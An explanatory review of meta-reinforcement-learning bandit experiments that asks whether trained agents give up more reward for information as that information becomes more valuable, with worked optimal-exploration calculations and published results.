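# Do Trained Agents Pay More for Information When It Is Worth More?

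## What it means for a trained agent to pay for information

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. The agent must choose between using what it already knows and trying something whose reward it does not know. Researchers call this the explore–exploit dilemma and often study it with bandits, tasks in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms", after the lever of a slot machine) whose average rewards are unknown at the start. An unfamiliar arm may give a low reward now, but what the agent learns from it can still be worth having if enough choices remain in which to use it.

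Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains one network on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones from experience held in memory, with its weights frozen. These networks often explore, and some give up reward when they do. Experiments can test whether they give up more when the information is worth more, and the result would help explain why they explore.

### Slow training, fast learning

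*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a robot cook. Every kitchen has its own layout, so a robot that started from nothing in each new home would need far too much practice, some of it dangerous. Meta-RL trains the robot in many kitchens beforehand, so that it learns a procedure for finding out where things are in a new one.

Learning therefore happens at two speeds. The slower learning, which Beck and colleagues call the outer loop, changes the network's weights over many tasks. The faster learning, the inner loop, happens within a single task. An agent's lifetime, or horizon, is the number of decisions it makes in one task before the task changes and what it learned is no longer useful.

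*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) introduced the basic method, now known as RL². It uses a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next and so serves as a memory. At every step the network receives its last action and the reward that followed. Duan and colleagues keep the internal state throughout a task and reset it when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over the whole task.

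That objective is enough to produce exploration, even though nothing in the reward refers to information. Early in training, the network's choices are close to random. Wang and colleagues encourage this in their bandit experiments with a bonus for unpredictable choices, which they lower to zero during training. Sometimes the network tries an arm that gives a good reward, and its memory holds the result. If its later choices use that memory, it earns more over the rest of the task, and the training algorithm credits the early pull with the reward that followed. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make such pulls more likely.

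Without memory, the network would give up reward on the same pull and gain nothing, because it could not act on the outcome. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this on two-armed bandits. When they withheld the reward input but kept the other inputs, performance fell to chance. With the reward input restored, a network trained on 20,000 tasks of 100 pulls each lost less reward on new bandits than two standard hand-designed rules, but more than the Gittins index, which they took as the optimal benchmark.

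Reward also has to count from the first step. Beck and colleagues point out that some meta-RL problems give the agent a period of exploration in which its results do not affect its score. The agent gives up no reward by exploring then, so those problems cannot be used to measure how much reward it would give up for information. RL² has no such period.

### The price of one pull

A common example, which appears in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, is a choice between a lever known to pay out half the time and a new lever with an unknown payoff. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the familiar lever instead pays exactly 0.5 on every pull. Suppose also that, across tasks, one new lever in five pays 1 on every pull and the other four pay nothing. One pull then shows the agent which kind of lever it has. Before that pull, the new lever's expected payoff is 0.2, so trying it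 means giving up 0.3 on average.

With 2 pulls left, trying the other machine is a mistake. The sure machine yields 1 in total, while one try followed by the better choice yields 0.8 in expectation, because only one pull remains to benefit from a good result. With 200 pulls left, the sure machine yields 100 and the same plan yields 119.6 in expectation. The try gives up 0.3 in expected immediate reward in both cases, but the value of information differs. This value is the expected gain in later reward from deciding with the information instead of without it, and it is 0.1 when one pull follows the try and 19.9 when 199 pulls follow.

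The 0.3 is the exploration cost, which is the expected immediate reward an agent gives up by choosing an informative option over the one that looks best on its present information. It depends on what the agent knows when it chooses, so it is still 0.3 even if the try returns 1. One observed choice doesn't show the most reward an agent would give up for information. To find that limit, an experimenter has to raise the sure payoff until the agent stops trying the unknown machine.

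Many experiments count exploratory choices instead of measuring the expected reward an agent gives up by making them. The count tracks this loss only when every exploratory choice gives up about the same amount. Trying ten different machines that each have an expected reward of 0.49, instead of taking a sure 0.5 each time, gives up 0.1 in total, a third of the loss from the single try above.

Randomness of choice is another common stand-in for paying for information. An agent that decides by coin flip will often take the worse-looking arm, whether or not it can use what it finds. The Horizon Task, a bandit experiment for people, separates random choice from paying for information. Each game opens with four instructed pulls, which in one condition show one arm three times and the other only once. The player then chooses freely, either once or six times. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions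 reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* found that with the longer horizon, people became willing to take the less familiar arm at a less favourable difference in observed reward, and their choices between equally familiar arms became less predictable. Only the first effect measures how many points people will give up for information. Participants in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* also chose options of lower expected value when the horizon was long. Random choice alone could produce that result, but they also shifted towards the options they knew less about.

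Total reward is the least informative of the three. On five-armed bandits with 10 pulls, Duan and colleagues' RL² agent earned 6.7 on average, while a greedy rule, which always takes the arm with the best record so far and never deliberately gives up reward for information, earned 6.6. With 500 pulls the gap was wider, 401.6 against 380.6, but a higher total does not show when the agent gave up reward for information or how much it gave up. Regret, the measure Wang and colleagues use, is the reward lost relative to always choosing the best arm, and it has the same limitation.

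### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Wang and colleagues ran one experiment in which the agent clearly paid for information. They gave it eleven arms and five pulls. Ten of the arms were ordinary: one, chosen at random as the target, gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1, so the expected reward from an untried ordinary arm was 1.4. The eleventh arm had an expected reward of only 0.55, but its exact reward identified the target. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first, giving up 0.85 in expected reward on that pull, and then pulled the target four times. The expected total reward from this strategy is 20.55, compared with 11 from trying ordinary arms until the target turns up and then staying with it.

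Two hypotheses could explain why a trained agent gives up reward to get information. One is that it explores because the information raises later reward, so it would stop if the information became sufficiently less useful. The other is that training has installed a fixed routine, and the agent explores the same way whatever the information is worth in the present task. In the eleven-arm experiment, every task lasted five pulls and the informative arm was always the same one. A fixed routine of pulling the eleventh arm and then the arm it indicates would therefore earn exactly as much as weighing the reward given up against the reward gained.

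Both hypotheses allow that exploration increased reward during training, but they differ on what the trained network responds to. The second is a serious possibility, since bandit agents in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) kept exploring even when training gave them no credit for reward in later episodes. A routine can also adapt to what the agent has seen. Thompson sampling does this by choosing each arm with the probability that it is best given the evidence so far, yet it would try the unknown machine in the example one time in five whether 2 or 200 pulls remain.

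The distinction matters for AI safety because of a hypothesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that sufficiently capable agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources or preserving themselves, because these help with almost any goal. Information is useful for most goals too. Meta-RL lets researchers test on a small scale whether trained networks learn to seek information as a means to other goals, since the reward contains no term for it. A network with a fixed routine will repeat the exploration that its training tasks favoured, while one that weighs the value of information could give up more reward for it when more depends on the answer, perhaps even in situations it wasn't trained for. Bandits are much simpler than the systems that worry safety researchers, but the same distinction applies to both.

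### Dose and response

Pharmacologists plot the size of a drug's effect against the dose to get a dose-response curve. The curve is better evidence of causation than a single comparison, because if the drug causes the effect, there should be little or no effect at a dose of zero, and the effect should change as the dose changes. Here the dose is the value of the information, and the response is how much the agent gives up to explore. An experimenter can raise the dose by adding decisions, widening the spread of the unknown payoffs, or raising the stakes of later choices.

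An agent that follows a fixed routine pays the same amount whatever the information is worth, so a plot of price paid against value is a flat line. An agent that weighs information should pay nothing when it is useless and accept higher prices as its value grows. If the experimenter holds the price constant, the curve becomes a step, because the agent should refuse when the information is worth less than the price and buy when it is worth more. At a price of 0.3 in the two-machine example, an ideal agent refuses with 2 or 3 pulls left, is indifferent with 4, and tries the unknown machine with 5 or more.

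Information is worth nothing when only one choice is left, because no later choice can benefit from it. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* therefore treats behaviour at a horizon of one as the baseline. Any preference for the unfamiliar at that horizon cannot be for the sake of later reward, so *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random* defines directed exploration as the change in information-seeking between horizons, rather than its level at either one.

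Varying the value of information in more than one way tests whether an agent responds to that value or only to one cue. If an agent pays more when the horizon grows, but not when a change in the spread of payoffs raises the value by the same amount, it has learned to respond to the number of remaining pulls, not to what the information is worth.

### One agent or many

A curve showing more exploration at longer horizons can mislead if each point comes from a different agent. Suppose one network is trained only on the two-machine task with 2 pulls, and another only on the version with 200. The first should learn to stay with the sure machine, and the second to try the unknown one and keep it if it turns out to be better. Exploration then rises with the horizon, as it should in theory. Yet each network may have learned a single unconditional habit, and the first might keep taking the sure machine's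 0.5 even if it were given 200 pulls. The rise would then come from training, which rewarded a different habit at each horizon, rather than from either network weighing whether to explore.

This is between-agent scaling, in which agents trained separately under different conditions explore by different amounts. In the main example, *Learning Not to Learn* (2020), Lange and Sprekeler trained separate networks for different lifetimes and different amounts of uncertainty about the payoffs. Under some conditions the networks explored and learned; under others they settled on a hard-coded choice of the safe arm. Longer lifetimes widened the range of conditions in which they learned. A later review, *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), describes these agents as able to "flexibly interpolate" between the two kinds of behaviour. The phrase fits the training method, but it is easy to misread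 as meaning that a single network switches between them.

The stronger finding is within-agent scaling, in which one agent with fixed weights changes how much it gives up for information when the horizon, spread or stakes change. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) trained RL²-type networks on the Horizon Task under varying limits on the number of bits needed to store the network. An input marked each game as short (one free choice) or long (six). The networks chose the less familiar arm more often in long games. They also chose the arm with the lower observed average more often, but the horizon accounted for only about 3% of the variation in that choice, against 20% for the less familiar arm. The horizon had a larger effect on choices of the less familiar arm in networks allowed more storage, which suggests that adjusting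 this kind of exploration takes a more complex network than exploring at a constant rate.

A single network can therefore explore more when it has longer to use the result. This rules out one unconditional habit, but the network could still have stored two routines, one for short games and one for long ones, and used its input to switch between them. These networks were trained on only two horizons, and a binary input indicated which one applied. That input has no setting for other numbers of remaining choices, such as three or twenty.

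## How much an ideal agent would pay

A network that explores more in long games than in short ones may still explore too much or too little in both. Judging it requires knowing how much immediate reward an ideal agent would give up to explore at each horizon, including horizons the network never trained on. For simple bandits, we can find this amount with a little algebra or a short numerical calculation.

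The ideal agent doesn't know the payoffs in the task it faces, but it knows how payoffs vary from task to task and how many decisions remain, and it revises its estimates correctly after every result. Its behaviour is therefore ideal only for a particular collection of tasks. Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst (2012), in *Meta-Learning of Exploration/Exploitation Strategies*, described the tasks they expected with a probability distribution over bandits, fixed the number of plays, and searched for the strategy with the lowest average regret. The strategies they found for two-armed bandits beat several general-purpose rules. If an experimenter compares a network with the ideal agent for tasks other than those the network was trained on, they may mistake behaviour that suited its training for a fault.

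We can find the ideal agent's choices by working backwards from the last decision. With one decision left, the agent takes the option with the higher expected payoff. With two left, it can work out what it would do at the last decision after each possible result of the first, and so what each first choice is worth in total. Bellman (1954) generalized this reasoning as dynamic programming. To get the best result from N stages, the agent makes the first choice that leads to the situation with the best achievable result over the remaining N − 1. In a bandit, the situation includes what the agent has learned, so this calculation gives information a value.

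### One unknown arm and a guaranteed payoff

Suppose each pull of an unknown arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0. Its success rate, the chance of a 1, stays the same throughout a task but differs between tasks, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent can instead pull an arm that always gives a reward of c. After some pulls of the unknown arm, its expected success rate is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of pulls plus two. This is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

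With one decision left, the agent should try the unknown arm only if the guaranteed payoff c is below 1/2. The break-even payoff, at which an ideal agent is indifferent between the two arms, is therefore 1/2.

With two decisions left, trying the unknown arm first has an expected payoff of 1/2. If it succeeds, which happens half the time, the agent pulls it again for an expected 2/3. If it fails, the agent takes the guaranteed payoff, c. The expected total is 1/2 + 1/3 + c/2, compared with 2c for taking the guaranteed payoff twice. The two are equal when c = 5/9, or about 0.556.

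The agent will thus turn down a sure 0.55 for an arm with an expected payoff of 0.50. The premium for information is the break-even payoff minus the arm's expected payoff, and it is the most expected payoff the agent will give up to explore on that decision. Here the premium is 1/18, or about 0.056. The information is worth exactly that much when the sure payoff is 5/9, because half the time the agent learns that the arm is good and then earns an average of 2/3 instead of 5/9 on its last decision, a gain of 1/9.

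With three decisions left, a first failure lowers the expected rate to 1/3, and the agent takes c twice. After a first success it pulls again, for an expected 2/3. A second success raises the expected rate to 3/4, so it pulls a third time, while a failure brings the rate back down to 1/2, so it takes c. The two decisions that follow a first success are therefore worth 2/3 + (2/3)(3/4) + c/3, or 7/6 + c/3. Trying the unknown arm is worth

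1/2 + ½(7/6 + c/3) + ½(2c) = 13/12 + 7c/6,

which equals 3c when c = 13/22, or 0.591. One more round of the same calculation gives 77/125 for four decisions.

| Decisions left | Break-even payoff | Premium for information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 5/9 = 0.556 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 13/22 = 0.591 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 77/125 = 0.616 | 0.116 |

Each extra decision raises the break-even payoff by less than the one before, but it keeps rising towards 1. This is because for any guaranteed payoff below 1, there is some chance that the unknown arm is better, and a long enough task makes that chance worth a trial.

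The ideal agent also explores first. *Prior Ordering and Monotonicity in Dirichlet Bandits* (2011) shows that with one known and one unknown arm, under conditions that equal-stakes decisions satisfy, once the known arm is the better choice, it remains so until the end. Taking the guaranteed payoff teaches the agent nothing and uses up a decision, so an unknown arm that was not worth trying before is even less worth trying afterward. *The Sequential Design of Bernoulli Experiments Including Switching Costs* shows that this rule still holds when switching arms has a cost, as does the "stay on a winner" rule, by which the agent pulls an arm again after a success. Berry, in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, proved the stay-on-a-winner rule for two unknown arms. A network that takes the guaranteed payoff for a while and then tries the unknown arm is not behaving ideally in a task of this kind, however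 much it explores in total.

The premium falls during a task both because fewer decisions remain and because the agent has less left to learn. With four decisions left, the agent will accept a premium of up to 0.116. If it then pulls the arm twice and sees one success and one failure, its expected rate is back at 1/2, but with two decisions left it will accept only 0.033. An agent with two decisions left that had learned nothing about the arm would accept up to 0.056. So 0.060 of the fall comes from having fewer decisions left, and another 0.022 from having less to learn. Thompson sampling also tends to explore less as evidence accumulates, although it ignores the number of decisions left. A decline in exploration is therefore weak evidence that an agent responds to that number. A cleaner test is to give the agent the same evidence and vary how many decisions it has left.

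### Spread and stakes

The value of information depends on how widely success rates vary, as well as on the number of decisions. Suppose the horizon stays at two and the expected success rate stays at 1/2, but success rates now follow a Beta(5,5) distribution, which clusters them around the middle. An agent that began with the uniform distribution would hold this belief after four successes and four failures. The standard deviation is 0.151, roughly half the 0.289 of the uniform case. One success now raises the expected rate only to 6/11, and the break-even payoff is 17/33, or 0.515. The premium drops from 0.056 to 0.015.

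There is a simple formula behind the drop. For an arm that pays 1 or 0, a success raises the expected rate by the variance of the rate divided by its mean. Putting this into the two-decision calculation gives a premium of

variance / (1 + mean),

whatever the shape of the distribution. At a mean of 1/2, the most informative arm possible is one that either always pays or never does. Its variance is 1/4 and its premium 1/6, three times that of the uniform arm. All of these arms succeed on half of all first pulls, so the average first payoff does not distinguish them. To set the right price, a network has to know how much success rates vary from task to task, either from its training or from a cue in its input.

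The premium depends on the spread in much the same way for arms whose payoffs follow a normal distribution. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, works out two examples with two decisions left, where an arm's payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 around its unknown average. The premium is 0.195 when the variance of that average is 1, and 0.113 when it is 1/2. Both figures are 0.276 times the typical change in the agent's estimate after one pull. For the arms above with payoffs of 1 or 0 and a mean of 1/2, the ratio is one third. In each case the premium is proportional to how far one result will shift the agent's estimate, and a wider spread raises the premium by making that shift larger.

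An experimenter can also leave the unknown arm alone and raise the stakes of the later choice. Suppose there are two decisions, the unknown arm is again uniform, and everything the agent earns on the second decision counts m times. Trying the unknown arm first is worth 0.5 + m/3 + mc/2, against c + mc for taking the guaranteed payoff throughout, so the break-even payoff is

(0.5 + m/3) / (1 + m/2).

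The break-even payoff is 0.556 when m is 1, 0.600 when m is 3 and 0.639 when m is 10. When m is 0, the information is useless and the break-even payoff is 0.5.

The break-even payoff never exceeds 2/3, however large m becomes. If the guaranteed payoff is higher than that, the unknown arm would look worse even after a success, so the agent would take the guaranteed payoff whatever it had seen. Information has no value, at any stakes, when every possible finding leads to the same decision. An ideal agent should therefore not explore at all in an experiment that raises the stakes but sets the guaranteed payoff at 0.7, and a lack of exploration there would not be evidence against the agent being tested.

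The formula also lets an experimenter match conditions that look different. For example, the break-even payoff is 13/22 both for three equal decisions and for two decisions where the second counts 2.4 times as much as the first.

However, uneven stakes can make an agent wait before trying an arm. Suppose the arm yields either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability, the alternative is a guaranteed payoff of 0.6, and three decisions have weights 1, 0.1 and 10. Trying the arm at once is worth 8.58 in expectation, and never trying it is worth 6.66. The best plan, worth 8.65, is to take the guaranteed payoff first and try the arm on the second decision, when a failure loses very little. Refusing the arm on the first decision would look like indifference to information, although the agent is only waiting until it can get the information at a smaller loss. *Prior Ordering and Monotonicity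 in Dirichlet Bandits* states the condition on the weights that rules out such waiting. Equal weights meet it, as do weights that shrink by a constant factor, but these three do not.

### An arm that usually loses

The benchmark for the main experiment on separately trained networks comes from a different task. Lange and Sprekeler used a safe arm that always gives a reward of 0 and an unknown arm whose average reward varies between tasks. This average follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p, the task spread. Single rewards vary around the average with standard deviation σ_l, the reward noise. The first pull of the unknown arm therefore always has an exploration cost of 1, while the value of the information changes.

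Consider an agent with T decisions that makes n trial pulls and then commits to whichever arm looks better. The trials cost n in expectation. Afterwards the agent has an estimate of the unknown arm's average that combines what it saw with what it knew beforehand. Across tasks this estimate averages −1, but it varies, and the agent profits only when it comes out above zero. The variance of the estimate is

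s² = σ_p⁴ / (σ_p² + σ_l²/n).

With many trials, s approaches σ_p, because the estimate approaches the truth. With very noisy payoffs it stays near zero, because a few trials barely move the estimate from −1. The expected return of the whole plan is

−n + (T − n) [s φ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s)],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ the share of the curve that lies below it. The expression in square brackets is the average gain on each decision after the trials, counting the estimate when it is positive and zero when it is not. With no trials the return is 0.

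(Lange and Sprekeler's appendix prints a different variance for the estimate, 1/(1/σ_p² + n/σ_l²). That is the uncertainty that remains about the arm's average after n trials. The calculation needs the spread of the estimate itself, which is σ_p² minus that amount.)

With σ_p and σ_l both at 1 and T at 100, one trial gives an average later gain of 0.0251 per decision and a total return of 1.49. Two trials give 0.0435 and 2.27, and three give 0.0533 and 2.17. Two is best, because a third trial costs more than the extra accuracy brings in. The same calculation for other lifetimes and spreads, with the noise held at 1, gives these results:

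| Decisions (T) | Task spread (σ_p) | Best number of trials | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 2.27 |
| 1000 | 1 | 10 | 61.6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 69.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 344.5 |

An ideal agent pays nothing for information when lifetimes are short or spreads are narrow, because the information is worth less than it costs. At a spread of 1 and a noise of 1, the best number of trials is zero for every lifetime up to 40 decisions and one at 41. A network that never explores on tasks where the best number is zero has therefore not failed to learn the value of information.

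When payoffs are noisier, the change at the threshold is abrupt. With σ_l at 3, the best number of trials jumps from zero for 367 decisions to nine for 368. A single trial of such a noisy arm would raise the later gain by less than 0.0001 per decision, far too little to make up for the loss of 1, and the agent needs several trials to learn enough to act on. Near the threshold, the expected return therefore has two peaks, one at no trials and one at several, as Lange and Sprekeler also found in their calculations. Because a small change in the task can greatly change ideal behaviour, a sudden jump in exploration does not by itself show that an agent ignores the value of information.

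As the spread σ_p widens from 0.5 to 1, 3 and 10, the expected return rises at every step, but the best number of trials goes from 0 to 2, stays at 2 and then falls to 1. At a spread of 10, the arm's average is usually far above or below zero, and one pull is enough to tell which. That pull loses 1 but adds 345.5 to later earnings. A second trial, made whatever the first one showed, would earn −1 on average, while acting on the first result would earn 3.49. The better estimate from the second trial would add only 0.96 to later earnings.

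The number of exploratory trials is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent values information. A network that cut its trials from two to one as the spread grew from 3 to 10 would be acting correctly, but a plot of trials against value would make it seem to value information less as it became worth more. The highest price an ideal agent will accept for its first trial does not fall as the spread grows. It would pay 300 for that trial at a spread of 10, but not even 1 at a spread of 0.5.

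### Quitting after bad draws

The formula assumes that the agent fixes the number of trials in advance. A better agent would decide after each payoff whether to continue, and quit if the arm seemed bad. Lattimore traces the ideal rule for one unknown arm to a 1956 paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin. Under this rule, the agent recalculates the unknown arm's break-even payoff after every pull and keeps pulling while it exceeds the guaranteed payoff. Once it no longer does, the agent takes the guaranteed payoff for the rest of the task.

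Even a little of this freedom noticeably reduces what the agent loses by exploring. Suppose there are 100 decisions, spread and noise are both 1, and the agent can make at most two trials but may skip the second. It should skip it whenever the first payoff is below about −0.40, which happens two times in three. The expected return rises from 2.27 to about 3.13. Because the agent makes its second trial only after an encouraging result, the expected loss from that trial falls from 1 to about 0.08. The agent also rarely abandons an arm that would have turned out well.

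The agent continues only if the first payoff is better than the arm's average of −1. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) proves a similar result for a broad class of arms. An agent that is indifferent at the start and tries the unknown arm should continue only if the payoff is at least as high as it expected. The agent tried the arm because it might turn out to be better than expected, so a disappointing payoff is enough reason to leave.

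The option to quit also lowers the threshold. With 25 decisions, no fixed number of trials is worth making, but an agent that makes up to three and can stop after any of them earns about 0.08 in expectation, so an ideal agent would try the arm. It would still refuse with 13 decisions or fewer. Even if a single pull revealed the arm's average exactly, the 12 decisions that followed would gain 0.0833 each, for a total just under the cost of 1. The true threshold is therefore between 14 and 25 decisions, whereas the fixed-trial formula gives 41. At a spread of 0.5, an ideal agent would still not try the arm, because perfect knowledge of it would gain only 0.42 over the remaining 99 decisions.

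Lange and Sprekeler call their calculation Bayes-optimal, but it finds the best plan only among those with a fixed number of trials. It correctly shows that a threshold exists and that longer lifetimes help an agent cross it. However, it overstates how long a lifetime must be for exploring to be worthwhile, so a network that explores a little below the calculated boundary may be closer to the ideal than the formula is.

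### Several unknown arms

So far the agent has had only one unknown arm. With several, it has to compare what it could learn from each, and the number of possible situations grows so fast that working backwards soon becomes impractical. In the 1970s, John Gittins solved this problem for tasks that go on forever and in which a reward's value shrinks by a constant factor, called the discount, with each step of delay. He showed that the agent can calculate a score for each arm from that arm alone, and do as well as possible by always pulling the arm with the highest score.

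This score, the Gittins index, is the break-even payoff. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff* (2026) describes it as the highest price worth paying for the chance to keep playing an arm. Equivalently, it is the highest discounted average reward per pull that a player can get from the arm by choosing when to stop. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, defines a version for tasks with an end. The player pays a fixed charge for each pull, can pull the arm up to a set number of times, and can quit at any point. The index is the highest charge at which starting is worthwhile.

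The definition gives a quick check on the break-even payoffs for the uniform arm. With up to four decisions, the best strategy is to pull the arm until the first failure. With three decisions, a player who does this collects an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 over an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 pulls. The ratio is 13/22, as before. For two and four decisions, it is 5/9 and 77/125.

A constant discount is equivalent to a fixed chance that the task will end after each decision, so the expected number of remaining decisions stays the same. In such a task, an ideal agent pays less for information over time only because it has learned more. A premium that shrinks at equal knowledge is ideal only when the end of the task is getting closer.

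The index is no longer guaranteed to be optimal when the task has a fixed end and more than one arm is unknown. In Lattimore's example with two decisions, the average of one arm has an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1, and the average of the other has a variance of 1/2. An agent following the index starts with the less uncertain arm as soon as that arm's expected payoff exceeds 0.082, but it would do better to start with the more uncertain one until that figure reaches 0.116. In Kaufmann's simulations of bandits with two unknown arms and up to 70 decisions, however, the index strategy did almost as well as the true optimum. So the Gittins index, which Wang and colleagues used as the optimum for their networks on bandits of 100 pulls, is a very good approximation to the true one. The index is exact when the choice is between a single unknown arm and a guaranteed payoff.

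The ideal agent also differs from standard exploration rules in how it treats the end of the task. Lattimore notes that the finite-horizon index gives an unfamiliar arm a bonus that shrinks to zero as the last decision approaches. UCB, a popular rule that adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average so far, ignores the end of the task, and its bonus for an arm keeps growing for as long as it doesn't choose that arm. Given a choice between the uniform arm and a guaranteed 0.58, Thompson sampling tries the uniform arm 42% of the time at any horizon. The ideal agent always tries it when at least three decisions remain and never when fewer do.

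## Bandit agents trained for different lifetimes and spreads

An ideal agent explores only when the information is worth more than the reward it expects to give up to get it. Lange and Sprekeler tested whether ordinary meta-RL training produces networks that explore in the same cases. They used the bandit from the calculations above, with a safe arm that always gives 0 and an unknown arm that averages −1 across tasks.

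### A separate network for each condition

Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² networks separately for each combination of task spread σ_p, reward noise σ_l and lifetime. During training, the unknown arm's average reward changed from task to task, while the spread, noise and lifetime stayed fixed. Each network had 48 recurrent units and trained on 30,000 tasks. Its input included a time stamp as well as the usual last action and reward.

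Two settings that affect how a network learns to explore changed during training. A bonus for unpredictable choices started high and fell almost to zero, while the discount factor rose from 0.4 to 0.999. At 0.4, a reward five steps away counts for about 1% of its size. Early in training, then, a pull received almost no credit for the later rewards it made possible, and only the bonus kept the networks trying both arms.

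Lange and Sprekeler measured exploration by giving the trained networks new tasks in which the unknown arm's average was exactly −1 and counting how often they pulled it. They averaged the counts over five training runs and over 100 test tasks for each of the 400 networks. The safe arm is always better in these tasks, and each pull of the unknown arm loses 1 on average, so the count also measures the average reward lost. In most experiments that count exploratory choices, the count doesn't measure lost reward.

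The count can still include pulls that are not exploration. Suppose the spread and the noise are both 3, and an ideal agent pulls the unknown arm once. In a quarter of these test tasks, the first reward is high enough to make the unknown arm look better than the safe one. The agent then pulls it again for the reward it expects, not for information.

### Where the networks explored

Networks trained with a wide enough spread relative to the noise pulled the unknown arm at first, then settled on the arm that seemed better. The rest, for which the spread was too narrow or the payoffs too noisy, always took the safe arm. As the calculation predicts, networks with longer lifetimes explored at noise levels where networks with shorter lifetimes did not.

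Lange and Sprekeler also examined the internal activity of two networks with a lifetime of 100. In the one that explored, the activity settled into one of two patterns, depending on which arm was better. In the one that didn't, it settled into a single pattern, and the network chose the safe arm even in tasks where the unknown arm was better. A network that never pulls the unknown arm receives a reward of 0 at every step, whether that arm is good or bad. It therefore gets no information about which arm is better, so this result is not strong evidence of a rigid habit. To test whether such a network could respond to high rewards from the unknown arm, an experimenter would first have to force a few pulls of it, as the Horizon Task does with people.

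The networks match the theory less closely than they first appear to. The variance in the paper's appendix and the assumption of a fixed number of trials, both discussed above, make the theoretical region where exploring is worthwhile too small, though neither affects the networks' measured pulls. The comparison still supports the weaker claim that the networks have a boundary between exploring and not exploring, and that it moves in the direction the theory predicts.

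Networks with longer lifetimes also got more practice. Each network trained on 30,000 tasks, so a lifetime of 100 meant 3 million pulls during training, while a lifetime of 10 would mean 300,000. Some of the extra exploration at longer lifetimes may therefore come from more practice. Practice can't explain the effect of spread, because networks with the same lifetime had the same number of pulls.

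### One thousand random seeds

Near the boundary, the expected return can peak both at no trials and at several. For example, with a spread of 1, a noise of 1.5 and a lifetime of 100, the return is 0 for no trials, −0.22 for one, 0.17 for two, 0.18 for three and −0.12 for four.

Lange and Sprekeler suspected that training could end at either peak. They chose a condition close to the boundary, on the side where their calculation favoured exploring, and trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance events of training. Some never pulled the unknown arm, while the others explored by widely varying amounts. When they repeated the test further from the boundary, on either side, all 1,000 networks behaved similarly.

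The sizes of the rewards suggest why the seed matters. A network that picks arms at random pulls the unknown arm about 50 times in 100 decisions and loses about 50 in reward. Learning to take the safe arm avoids all of that loss, and in the example above, learning to explore well would add only 0.18 more. Training therefore pushes the network much harder to abandon the unknown arm than to use it sparingly. A network that abandons the arm before learning to use the results no longer gets the experience it would need to learn this. The gain from exploring well is much larger far inside the exploring region, about 70 at a spread of 3 and a noise of 1.

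Some of the networks that never explored might also have changed strategy if they had trained on more than 30,000 tasks. In a grid-world task, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found that agents kept to an inferior strategy for long periods before switching abruptly to a better one, and that different runs passed through different strategies. Bandit networks may not behave this way.

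Because of this split, average exploration can rise smoothly with lifetime even if no network gradually explores more as information becomes more valuable. Suppose every network makes either five trial pulls or none, and the share that explores is 10% at one lifetime, 50% at a longer one and 90% at a still longer one. The average number of trial pulls then rises from 0.5 to 2.5 to 4.5.

Language models show the same effect. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of successes and one of failures. As model size increased, average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

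With only five training runs per condition, as in Lange and Sprekeler's main grid, an average of two trials could mean that all five networks made two, or that two networks made five and the other three made none. Lange and Sprekeler warn against drawing conclusions from averages over many trained networks. An experimenter who wants to know how many trials a network makes has to report each network's result separately, or at least show how the results are distributed.

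### Reward on larger bandits

Two earlier papers covered a wider range of tasks, but they measured total reward. Duan and colleagues trained RL² networks on bandits with 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls. Each pull gave a reward of 1 or 0, and each arm's success rate was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) used the same grid and added a task with 50 arms and 1,000 pulls. Its network, SNAIL, can look up individual past steps, whereas a recurrent network has to carry forward everything it needs in its internal activity. The table gives the average total reward per task.

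| Pulls | Arms | Greedy rule | Gittins index | RL² | SNAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| 500 | 5 | 380.6 | 405.8 | 401.6 | 408.1 |
| 500 | 10 | 395.0 | 437.8 | 432.5 | 432.4 |
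| 500 | 50 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 | 442.6 |
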